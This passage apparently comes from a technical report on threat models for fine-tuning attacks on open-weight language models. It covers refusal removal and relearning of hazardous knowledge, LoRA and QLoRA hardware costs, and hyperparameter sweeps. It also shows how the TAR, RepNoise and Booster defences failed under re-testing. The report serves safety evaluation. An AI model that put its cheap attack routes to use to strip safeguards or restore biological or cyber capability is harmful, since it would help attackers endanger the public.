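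The attacked model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and lower than o3 on the other three internal tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

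The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in protocols. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Its clearest lead was on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but the original gpt-oss had also beaten the other open models there. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

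The cybersecurity attack achieved much less. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On simulated networks, which required a whole chain of steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

How much an attacker gains from a large budget depends partly on why the model fails. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to overcome these. Repeated attempts helped somewhat, and OpenAI estimated that 367 tries per challenge would raise success on the professional set to 75%. That many tries might be practical for someone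 searching published code for flaws but would be conspicuous on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better. Their datasets were fairly small and their tools were basic. They also did not continue pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so they did not test whether the model could relearn from them. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in pretraining, but the team saw no effect when they compared gpt-oss with the similar o4-mini. The experiment provides little evidence about how a model with stricter filtering would respond to the same attacker.

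Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models either, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. This supports their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. But the conclusion concerns the models available in 2025, and they warn that a series of releases that each add only a little could still reach a dangerous level. By September 2026, Anthropic was arguing that the open-weight GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

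The study by Wallace and colleagues is a better template for an attacker's skill and aims than for quantities, because they published only high-level details to avoid helping real attackers. Another developer can model the same kind of attacker, an expert with a seven-figure budget, but can't reproduce the attack step by step.

### Whether AI agents remove the skill barrier

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or browser. If an agent could prepare data, run fine-tuning, diagnose failures and check the results, someone with money but no expertise could use it to carry out an attack that now requires a specialist. The gap between attacker tiers would narrow, because agents would do much of the skilled work that separates them.

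The one-command tool is a limited precedent for tampering by an agent. Its release coincided with an almost fourfold rise in the monthly output of uncensored models, but it automates a single known method. An agent would have to make decisions that the tool doesn't require, such as which text to train on and what to change after a failed run.

AI already did part of this work in the gpt-oss study. o3 inserted the errors into laboratory protocols and listed the websites the team needed to block so that gpt-oss couldn't look up solutions to the hacking challenges. Experts still designed the attack, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

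An agent also doesn't remove every other barrier. The attacker still has to pay for computing. A novice may be unable to tell whether the finished model gives correct answers about a pathogen, and the agent could wrongly assure them that it does. A closed agent might refuse the job, and its provider might notice the attempt. An attacker could use an uncensored open-weight agent instead, though it would be less capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so this disadvantage may not last long.

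A developer can test how much AI agents help unskilled attackers by giving an agent the weights, a fixed budget and the attacker's goal, with a non-expert supervising it. If the result comes close to what a specialist achieves with the same budget, attackers' lack of skill offers little protection. Developers whose claims rely on attackers lacking skill should either report such a test or state that they assume attackers work without a capable agent.

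### Matching the attacker to the harm

Which attackers a developer should defend against depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns novices who could create a known biological threat with a model's help. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A developer worried about both harms would need at least two threat models for the same weights.

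For the biological threat, the simulated attacker should have more than a novice's skills and budget, because a novice can download a model that someone with far more resources has modified. The safeguard has to withstand the most capable person likely to tamper with the model and share the result. The surveys show that many people remove refusals and share the modified models. If the safeguard is that the model lacks biological knowledge, the developer has to judge whether anyone with the skill to add it would do so and publish the result.

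The 300-million-token attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model is beyond a hobbyist who can only run a one-command tool. One person who knows how to train models could plausibly carry it out, given several weeks to find the text and test the results. That person roughly matches RAND's second tier, with machine-learning skills in place of hacking skills. A safeguard that withstood the attack would have passed a meaningful test against such a person, provided the test allowed for repeated attempts. It would not have been tested against anything like OpenAI's simulated team, which could do much more training and had experts to design the data.

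## Setting how the weights may be changed: full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning

The hardware an attacker needs depends on how many parameters they train. Full-parameter fine-tuning, which may change every weight, takes a small cluster for a large model, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning often takes only a single graphics card. A threat model therefore has to include full fine-tuning to cover the best-equipped attackers and parameter-efficient fine-tuning to cover many of the most likely ones.

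### How LoRA changes a model

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, the usual parameter-efficient method, as a way to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each.

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Let $W$ be one of these, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

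$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } d \times r, \quad A \text{ is } r \times k$$

Whoever runs the training chooses a small rank $r$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged at first, and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have

$$r(d + k) = 16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

entries, or 0.8% as many. The added matrices for a whole model make up an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of when LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning, gives 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-16 adapter would have a sixteenth of that, about 44 million.

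LoRA can still change the whole model, because $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$ and every entry of $W'$ can differ from the original. The rank limits how varied the changes can be, because every column of $BA$ is a weighted sum of the $r$ columns of $B$. Raising the rank loosens this limit, and at the full rank of the original matrices LoRA can make roughly the same changes as full fine-tuning. After training, the attacker can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, which produces a model with the same size and speed as the original.

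### Memory and hardware

Most of the memory in full fine-tuning holds values that training needs in addition to the model's weights. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The common training algorithm Adam also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB, and a 70-billion-parameter model about 1.1 TB.

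LoRA needs gradients and averages only for the adapter. The frozen weights still take 2 bytes each, or 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model, and a rank-16 adapter adds about 0.7 GB. Quantised LoRA (QLoRA) stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and converts it back to 16 bits for calculations. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB this way.

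| Method | Bytes per parameter | 6.9 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 110 GB | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights only | 2 | 14 GB | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Quantised LoRA, frozen weights only | 0.5 | 3.5 GB | 4 GB | 35 GB |

These are minimum figures for each set-up. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results the model computes from the text, which grows with batch size and passage length. Quantised weights take a little more than 4 bits each in practice. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

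Large data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's A100 have up to 80 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model needs at least two of them. The 70-billion-parameter model would fill 14, not counting the memory for intermediate results, so in practice it needs two eight-GPU servers. Companies and well-funded university groups own such machines. Others can rent them, but they have to know how to split a training run across many GPUs.

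LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB consumer card. Judging by the result for 65 billion parameters, quantised LoRA should fit a 70-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB professional card. Dettmers and colleagues used it to train a 33-billion-parameter model on a single consumer card in under 12 hours. People still use the method because it needs so little hardware. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) credits it and related techniques with making it possible to fine-tune models of several billion parameters on one commodity GPU.

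The defender may need more hardware than the attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB GPUs to train the TAR defence into an 8-billion-parameter model, which an attacker could then fine-tune with LoRA on a gaming GPU.

A developer should not treat 128 GB as a hard barrier to full fine-tuning, because 16 bytes per parameter is a convention and attackers can use less. Hu and colleagues reported that full fine-tuning of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took 1.2 TB, or about 7 bytes per parameter. Storing Adam's averages at 8-bit precision saves around 6 of the 16 bytes. An attacker can also move some of the training state into the computer's ordinary memory, though this slows training.

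Hardware becomes an obstacle again for the largest models, even with quantised LoRA. At a trillion parameters, the 4-bit weights alone take up 500 GB, which requires seven 80 GB GPUs. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would require 200 of the same GPUs.

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. For each token, full fine-tuning of an $N$ by $N$ matrix takes about $3N^2$ multiplications: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers and $N^2$ to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for the adapter. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA takes 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning. A limit on computation alone therefore barely distinguishes the two methods, while a limit on memory can rule out full fine-tuning and still allow LoRA.

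### Refusal removal: the cheaper method is about as strong

Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove refusals from Llama 2 in 2023. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* cites their work among several early results in which a few harmful examples were enough to remove refusals.

The best current comparison comes from *TamperBench*, which attacked 21 models under its 10% limit on lost ability. Average harmfulness was 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA. The most effective attack averaged 0.84 and used a form of LoRA, trained on harmful examples with an added jailbreak prompt. For this aim, the choice of training examples mattered at least as much as the choice of weights to train.

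LoRA also worked on larger models. In preliminary tests, it raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. *TamperBench* did not run full fine-tuning at these sizes. Full fine-tuning might have scored higher, but there was little room for improvement.

The extra freedom of full fine-tuning can be a disadvantage. When *TamperBench* searched without a utility constraint, full fine-tuning badly damaged Qwen3-8B.

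Thinking Machines Lab found a similar match between LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmless tasks. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate each time. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much per step as full fine-tuning and reached the same final error.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning just as closely in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. The study's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model very little information. Each attempt at a problem is marked right or wrong, which yields about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. The experiments used mathematics problems. If the result holds for other tasks, an attacker who copied OpenAI's reinforcement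 learning on gpt-oss could save memory by using LoRA, but would still need the tasks, a way to score the attempts, and the computation to run them.

Quantising the frozen weights seems to have little effect on performance. Dettmers and colleagues report in *QLoRA* that 4-bit training matched 16-bit training, and *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) also reports no loss of performance. However, many of the comparisons with full fine-tuning in *QLoRA* used models of up to 3 billion parameters, so equal performance at 65 billion is partly an extrapolation.

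### Relearning: the adapter can run out of room

In the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, when the dataset held more information than the low-rank LoRA adapter could store, LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then learned more slowly. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to underperform at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

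This matters more for relearning than for refusal removal. *LoRA Without Regret* gives two approximations that help estimate the capacity each needs: a network can store at most about 2 bits per parameter, and typical training text contains about 1 bit per token that the model cannot already predict. On these figures, an adapter would need roughly half as many parameters as a text has tokens to memorise it completely.

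| Attack | Training text | Parameters needed to memorise it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal removal, longest harmful run in the Safety Gap experiments | 77,000 tokens | 39,000 |
| Relearning, running example | 300 million tokens | 150 million |

Even a rank-1 adapter has many times the capacity that the first attack needs. A rank-16 adapter of the size used on Llama-3.1-8B, with 44 million parameters, would be too small for the second attack, but a rank-256 adapter with 700 million parameters would be more than enough.

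The estimate could be wrong in either direction. An attacker wants the model to learn a subject, which takes less capacity than memorising every sentence. But 2 bits per parameter is a maximum that networks approach only after very long training, and technical text on an unfamiliar subject may contain more than 1 bit per token. When the data exceeds the available capacity, the model still learns, but less efficiently, so the attacker needs more tokens or steps to reach the same score.

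An attacker can use a bigger adapter and still need far less memory than full fine-tuning. At 16 bytes per parameter, the rank-256 adapter takes about 11 GB. The frozen weights of the 6.9-billion-parameter model take another 14 GB, for a total of 25 GB, less than a quarter of the 110 GB that full fine-tuning needs. Quantising the frozen weights would bring the total under 24 GB, so the attack would fit on one consumer card, though it would run slowly.

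Full fine-tuning will probably still relearn a large subject from fewer tokens than LoRA in some cases. According to Thinking Machines Lab, researchers agree that LoRA does worse when training resembles pretraining, with very large datasets. Relearning a whole subject is closer to that than removing refusals is. But neither the lab's experiments nor Baseten's involved knowledge that a developer had removed or filtered out, so they support only a prediction about relearning attacks, which a developer would have to test.

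### Why a defence can withstand one method and fail against the other

A defence that withstands full fine-tuning can still fail against LoRA, even though full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA can reach. TAR's uneven record against parameter-efficient attacks is evidence of this.

The likely reason is that a defence such as TAR leaves harmful versions of the model within the attacker's reach but makes them hard to find with ordinary fine-tuning steps from the released weights. LoRA adjusts $A$ and $B$ instead of $W$, so it takes a different route from the same starting point. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support. It breaks the trained weight matrices down into their main directions of change and finds very different structures after the two methods. The paper doesn't study defences, so the link to tamper resistance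 remains a hypothesis.

Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the weakness to the attacks they simulated while training the defence. For biology, these varied in their text and learning rate. The choice of simulated attacks also mattered in another experiment, which tested attacks that fine-tune the model on harmless text before switching to biology. Accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions rose to 58.7% after these attacks when TAR's training had left them out, but was only 29.7%, close to guessing, when the training had included them. The team expects that similar additions to the training could deal with parameter-efficient attacks. That may be right, but a defender can add only the attacks they think of before release.

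A defence tested only against LoRA can fail for a simpler reason, which is that the test was weak. There are several ways to run LoRA badly:

- Training only some layers. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, and many later papers copied them. Thinking Machines Lab found that this learned more slowly than adapting the other large matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters.
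- Reusing the learning rate from full fine-tuning. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher, so a borrowed rate can make the attack look feeble.
- Using very large batches. In some experiments these hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

Attackers can avoid these mistakes without doing any research. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a page in the documentation of a widely used training library, explains how to reproduce the study's results. Low-rank methods also keep improving. Tastan's *LoFT* describes a newer one that substantially narrows the remaining gap with full fine-tuning. A safeguard that withstood the LoRA of 2021 may therefore not withstand the methods attackers can run today.

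*TamperBench* reports very different results from two LoRA tests, either of which a developer could describe as testing "resistance to LoRA fine-tuning". When the attack had at most 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful, a tuned version of the Booster defence on Qwen3-8B kept harmfulness to 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of the two defences in this experiment ended with harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

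A paper that claims durability should therefore report results for full fine-tuning and LoRA separately, with the settings tuned for each. For LoRA, it should also report the number of trained parameters, the layers they cover and the precision of the frozen weights. Averaging results over both methods can hide a failure, because an attacker can choose whichever method works. Claims are already hard to compare across papers because, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes, the models, data, batch sizes and other settings all vary.

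If a developer can run only one thorough test of a refusal safeguard, LoRA is the better choice, because it is about as effective as full fine-tuning and far more people can run it. A safeguard based on missing knowledge should be tested with both methods. In the running example, the developer should train on the 300 million tokens once with full fine-tuning and again with an adapter of at least 150 million parameters, since a smaller adapter might fail only because it has too few parameters to store the knowledge.

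## Setting the attacker's freedom to search: settings, optimisers and repeated attempts

A limit of 500 steps applies to a single training run. If the run fails, the attacker can reload the original weights and train for another 500 steps with different settings. Making a series of such attempts and keeping the best result is called a sweep. A threat model that limits the steps in each run but not the number of runs leaves the attacker's total training unlimited.

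### Settings that leave the step count unchanged

Besides choosing between full fine-tuning and LoRA, an attacker can change several things without adding a step:

- The learning rate.
- The schedule, which raises or lowers the learning rate during the run. Many schedules begin with a warm-up, a stretch of small updates that gradually grow.
- The optimiser, which is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam is the usual choice, but there are many others.
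- The batch size.
- The random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples.

Nobody can calculate the best combination in advance. Attackers and testers both have to find it by trying.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt breaks the safeguard with probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

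$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each 500-step attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, an attacker who makes 40 attempts uses 20,000 steps in total and succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{40} = 0.985$. A developer who tested the same safeguard with one run would probably see the attack fail, and could truthfully report that the model withstood 500 steps.

| Attempts | Total steps | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ |
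|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 40 | 20,000 | 33% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

The attacker can also stop as soon as one attempt works. With $p = 0.1$, attackers need about ten attempts on average, or 5,000 steps, and just over half succeed within seven attempts.

Independence is a strong assumption. It is reasonable if success depends on luck, such as the order of the training examples, because a new seed gives a new chance. But the 10% might instead be the probability that this kind of attack works on the model at all. In that case 40 attempts are no better than one, since they would all succeed or all fail. A real sweep can also have a higher chance of success than the formula gives, because the attacker can use the results of early attempts to choose settings for later ones.

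Testers can use the same formula to decide how many runs they need. If an attack works 10% of the time, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. After 40 failures in a row, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 7%. At a rate of 7%, an attacker with 40 attempts would still succeed about 95% of the time. Testers should therefore make more attempts than the threat model allows the attacker.

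### TAR's 26 test attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR biology safeguard against 26 attacks, each with 500 steps. Two were plain versions that fine-tuned every weight on biology text. The other 24 mostly changed one thing at a time:

- Six used different text, including harmless text and hazardous text that the team had kept out of the defence's training.
- Six used other optimisers.
- Six changed the learning rate or its schedule.
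- Four used smaller or larger batches.
- Two used LoRA.

The team ran 26 attacks for biology but 24 for chemistry and cybersecurity, because it had no equally good unseen text for those two fields. It ran every attack with three seeds, so biology took 78 runs and 39,000 steps, nearly twice the total in the 40-attempt example.

This was a serious effort, but it covered a narrow range of learning rates. The highest was only 20 times the lowest, and 24 of the 26 attacks used the same two rates as the simulated attacks in TAR's training. The team acknowledges that TAR was less reliable at some rates not used in its training. Changing one thing at a time also left most combinations, such as LoRA with a warm-up, untested.

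The list also grew during development, as the team found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR. Adding them was good practice, but the team then trained the defence to resist at least one of them, so TAR may perform better against the listed attacks than against attacks the team never thought of.

The headline result, 35.2% accuracy on hazardous biology questions after tampering, is an average over all 26 attacks. An average is useful for comparing defences, but an attacker keeps only the best result. For example, 24 hypothetical attacks that reached 33% and two that reached 62% would also average 35.2%, but the attacker would keep a model with 62% accuracy, which has regained most of the knowledge that the defence suppressed.

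### Small changes that reversed published results

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. The RepNoise paper claimed that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues kept to both papers' threat models, so they attacked only by fine-tuning, and used the defended models that the original teams had released.

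The smallest change Qi and colleagues made to the original RepNoise tests was to shuffle the training data, which had always been in the same order. They ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates. At two of the rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

A re-test of TAR repeated three of the original attacks at 1,000 steps, with five seeds each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the five runs, so the TAR team had measured correctly but had happened to get runs that favoured the defence.

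Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and found a cause, a software fault that had overridden their choice of seeds. As a result, their tests used only data orders that had already appeared in the defence's training. Once they corrected the fault, the defence held for 500 steps across several orders but became erratic after that. Their revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, where the first version claimed thousands. The re-test overturned the claim for 1,000 steps and above but not the 500-step results, which use three seeds for each attack.

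Other changes, nearly as minor, also made attacks more reliable. When Qi and colleagues ran the RepNoise attack with a widely used training library instead of the original team's code, it succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The two programs also differed in small ways, such as which parts of each example counted towards the training error, so the experiment doesn't isolate one cause. Against TAR, changing only the learning-rate schedule made an attack that had sometimes failed succeed consistently. TAR had worked partly by making the first steps of an attack unstable, and the new schedule largely avoided that instability.

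One change required no training. Qi and colleagues put the multiple-choice questions into the chat format that the model was built for and read the answers from its full replies. The first released TAR model then scored above 45%, compared with about 25% in the standard test, which had failed to detect that much of the knowledge was still there. The TAR team had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and a second version trained without that text no longer had the weakness. But the second version often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, and it solved only 4.8% of school mathematics problems in one test set, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

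Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and a claim about a model should likewise specify the permitted changes to the weights. The comparison does not hold for repeated attempts, because an attacker can start each one from a fresh copy of the model, while a burglar does not get a fresh safe.

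### A systematic search: TamperBench

*TamperBench* makes the search part of the test. It covers 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Nine attacks run against each model:

- Two fine-tune on harmless text, to imitate accidents. One changes every weight and the other uses LoRA.
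- Two fine-tune on harmful examples, again with one of each kind.
- One fine-tunes on harmful examples translated into French.
- Three teach the model to respond to a jailbreak prompt.
- One leaves the weights alone and manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt.

Search software ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, or 6,720 in all, using the scores from earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. It could vary the learning rate by a factor of 1,000, the run length from 16 to 1,024 steps, the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The team then discarded the trials that failed the utility constraint and kept the most harmful of the rest. Because the software optimised only for harmfulness, it could use trials on models that the team would later discard. Optimising for both harmfulness and utility might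 find stronger attacks.

| Test | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps | Result reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| TAR's own biology tests | 78 | 500 | 39,000 | Average |
| Seed re-test of TAR by Qi and colleagues | 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | Full range |
| *TamperBench*, one model and one fine-tuning attack | 40 | 16 to 1,024 | Up to 40,960 | Best that passes the utility constraint |

For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. Worst-case scores for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller models tended to score lower, but mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. After tampering, the smallest Qwen base model refused about as often as the largest across the malicious attacks.

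One of the jailbreak-based attacks was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, so an attacker or tester who used only that one would have missed the worst case on the other seven. Of the five published defences, TAR lowered the worst case the most, by 0.12, but the model had lost much of its general ability before any attack. Averaged over the malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, although an attacker who chose the right attack could get past most of this protection.

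The team also added seven existing defences to its toolkit, reusing the original code for some of them, and applied each to three models with about 8 billion parameters. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the general ability of the Llama models, and harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

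These results are strong evidence against the defences as published. However, the team mostly used the settings from the original papers, and a defence might do better with settings chosen for each model. The team also could not confirm that RSN-Tune worked even with the original code, so that result may be weak evidence about the idea behind it. The experiments cover only refusal, and a sweep against defences that rely on missing knowledge could turn out differently.

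### A defence that worked against a weaker attacker

Several of the seven defences were designed for weaker attackers, so *TamperBench* also ran the limited LoRA attack mentioned earlier, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. It ran 40 trials to find the strongest such attack on the undefended model, tuned the defence against it, and then searched again for the strongest attack on the defended model.

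Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A variant of TAR cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. However, neither defence held against the full-strength LoRA attack.

Booster's result on Qwen3-8B depended on the limits on the weak attacker's steps and data, not on a careless search, since the attacker still had 40 trials. At the benchmark's usual 16 examples per step, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, of which only about 20 would be harmful. Such an attacker resembles a customer who hides harmful examples from a company's fine-tuning service, or a developer whose data contains some by accident. Someone with the weights has nobody to hide from and can train on harmful examples alone. Booster's result could therefore support a claim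 about accidents or fine-tuning services, but not about deliberate attacks on an open-weight model.

### Whether weak attackers search this widely

Developers of a defence can reply that most attackers will never run 40 trials. Somebody who follows an online guide may try once or twice and give up. If so, the best result from 40 trials represents a rare attacker, and a defence that stops most single attempts would still prevent some harm. Qi and colleagues accept that making attacks harder on average could be valuable, but point out that it gives no security in the worst case.

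A small search, however, can provide much of the benefit of a large one. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* compares searches of different sizes over 96 versions of an abliteration attack. Twenty versions picked at random averaged 60% of the full search's success rate, and ten versions chosen for their results on a separate set of questions achieved 85%. The scoring was generous to the attacker, since a question counted as answered if any one version got the model to answer it. A real attacker would have to keep several altered models and compare their replies. Even so, a patient hobbyist could make ten attempts, particularly as they involve no training.

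Unskilled attackers can also benefit from searches that other people ran. The library that made the RepNoise attack more reliable has been improved by its users over years, and a beginner gets those improvements just by installing it. If one competent person publishes settings that break a popular model, anyone who uses those settings later needs only one attempt. The threat model should therefore allow as many attempts as would be made by the most persistent attacker likely to share what they find.

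The reply is stronger when the damage is accidental, because ordinary developers do not look for the most harmful settings. For that threat model, the average or typical result is more informative than the worst one.

Giving the attacker more freedom to search does not always produce a stronger attack. *TamperBench* ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one optimiser, then another 70 in which the software could choose between three. The attacks were no stronger with the extra optimisers. Using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 helped more, raising the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. This model had no added defence, though, and the choice of optimiser could matter more against a defence that disrupts a particular optimiser.

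### What a search costs

A sweep for refusal removal takes very little compute. The longest harmful fine-tuning run in the Safety Gap experiments took 24 steps, so forty runs of that length would take 960 steps, fewer than a single run at the top of the *TamperBench* range.

For relearning, the training itself becomes expensive. Forty full runs of the attack with 300 million tokens would use 12 billion. An attacker can avoid most of this by testing settings on short runs and continuing only with the promising ones:

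| Stage | Runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short trials | 40 | 15 million | 600 million |
| Longer trials of the best settings | 5 | 60 million | 300 million |
| Full attack | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| All stages | 46 | | 1.2 billion |

The staged search takes four times as much compute as one full run, instead of 40 times. It works only if short runs predict long ones, which may not be true for some defences. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR models, the training error stayed high and flat for hundreds of steps before it began to vary between runs. Simulating longer attacks during the defence's training made the flat stretch longer. An attacker who abandoned every run that showed no early progress could therefore discard runs that would have succeeded. Forcing attackers to finish every run would help the defender, but the TAR experiments did not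 include a staged search, so it is unknown by how much.

Attackers also have to test each model to know which to keep. Every trial in *TamperBench* included a harmfulness test and 560 questions on general ability. The attack on internal representations took seven to eight times as much compute per run as a fine-tuning attack, so *TamperBench* ran it with fixed settings. It did comparatively little harm to the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may be partly because its settings were not optimised.

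The difficulty of testing whether an attack worked depends on the attacker's aim. Anyone can see whether a model has stopped refusing by reading a few replies. Judging whether it has correctly relearned virology takes an expert or a reliable set of questions and answers, so a novice without either could run 40 relearning attempts and be unable to identify the best one.

When an attacker picks the highest-scoring of many tampered models, its score is also partly luck. Suppose 40 tampered models are equally harmful and the test has a random error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The top model will appear about 0.04 more harmful than it is. An attacker can correct for this by retesting the top few models on new questions. Developers who report the worst case from a sweep should do the same, or they will slightly overstate the attack's effect.

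A developer making a claim about the 6.9-billion-parameter model therefore has to specify whether 300 million tokens is the limit for each attempt or for the whole search. If it covers the whole search, an attacker who makes 40 equal attempts has 7.5 million tokens for each. If it applies to each attempt, the staged search fits within the limit, and the developer should give the total budget as 1.2 billion tokens.

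## Setting the attacker's access to data

A limit of 1.2 billion training tokens doesn't determine which text the attacker trains on. Training on one page a thousand times uses as many tokens as training on a thousand different pages, but the model learns much less. A threat model must therefore also specify how much distinct text the attacker has, how closely it relates to the missing subject, and who had to find or write it.

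### Refusal removal needs very little text

The 51 examples in the Safety Gap experiments would fit on a few pages. Similar results date back to at least 2023. Casper and colleagues cite many papers in which fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, including ones from that year by Qi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. An attacker gains little from more text. The *TamperBench* attack did only slightly better with 3,000 harmful examples than with 64.

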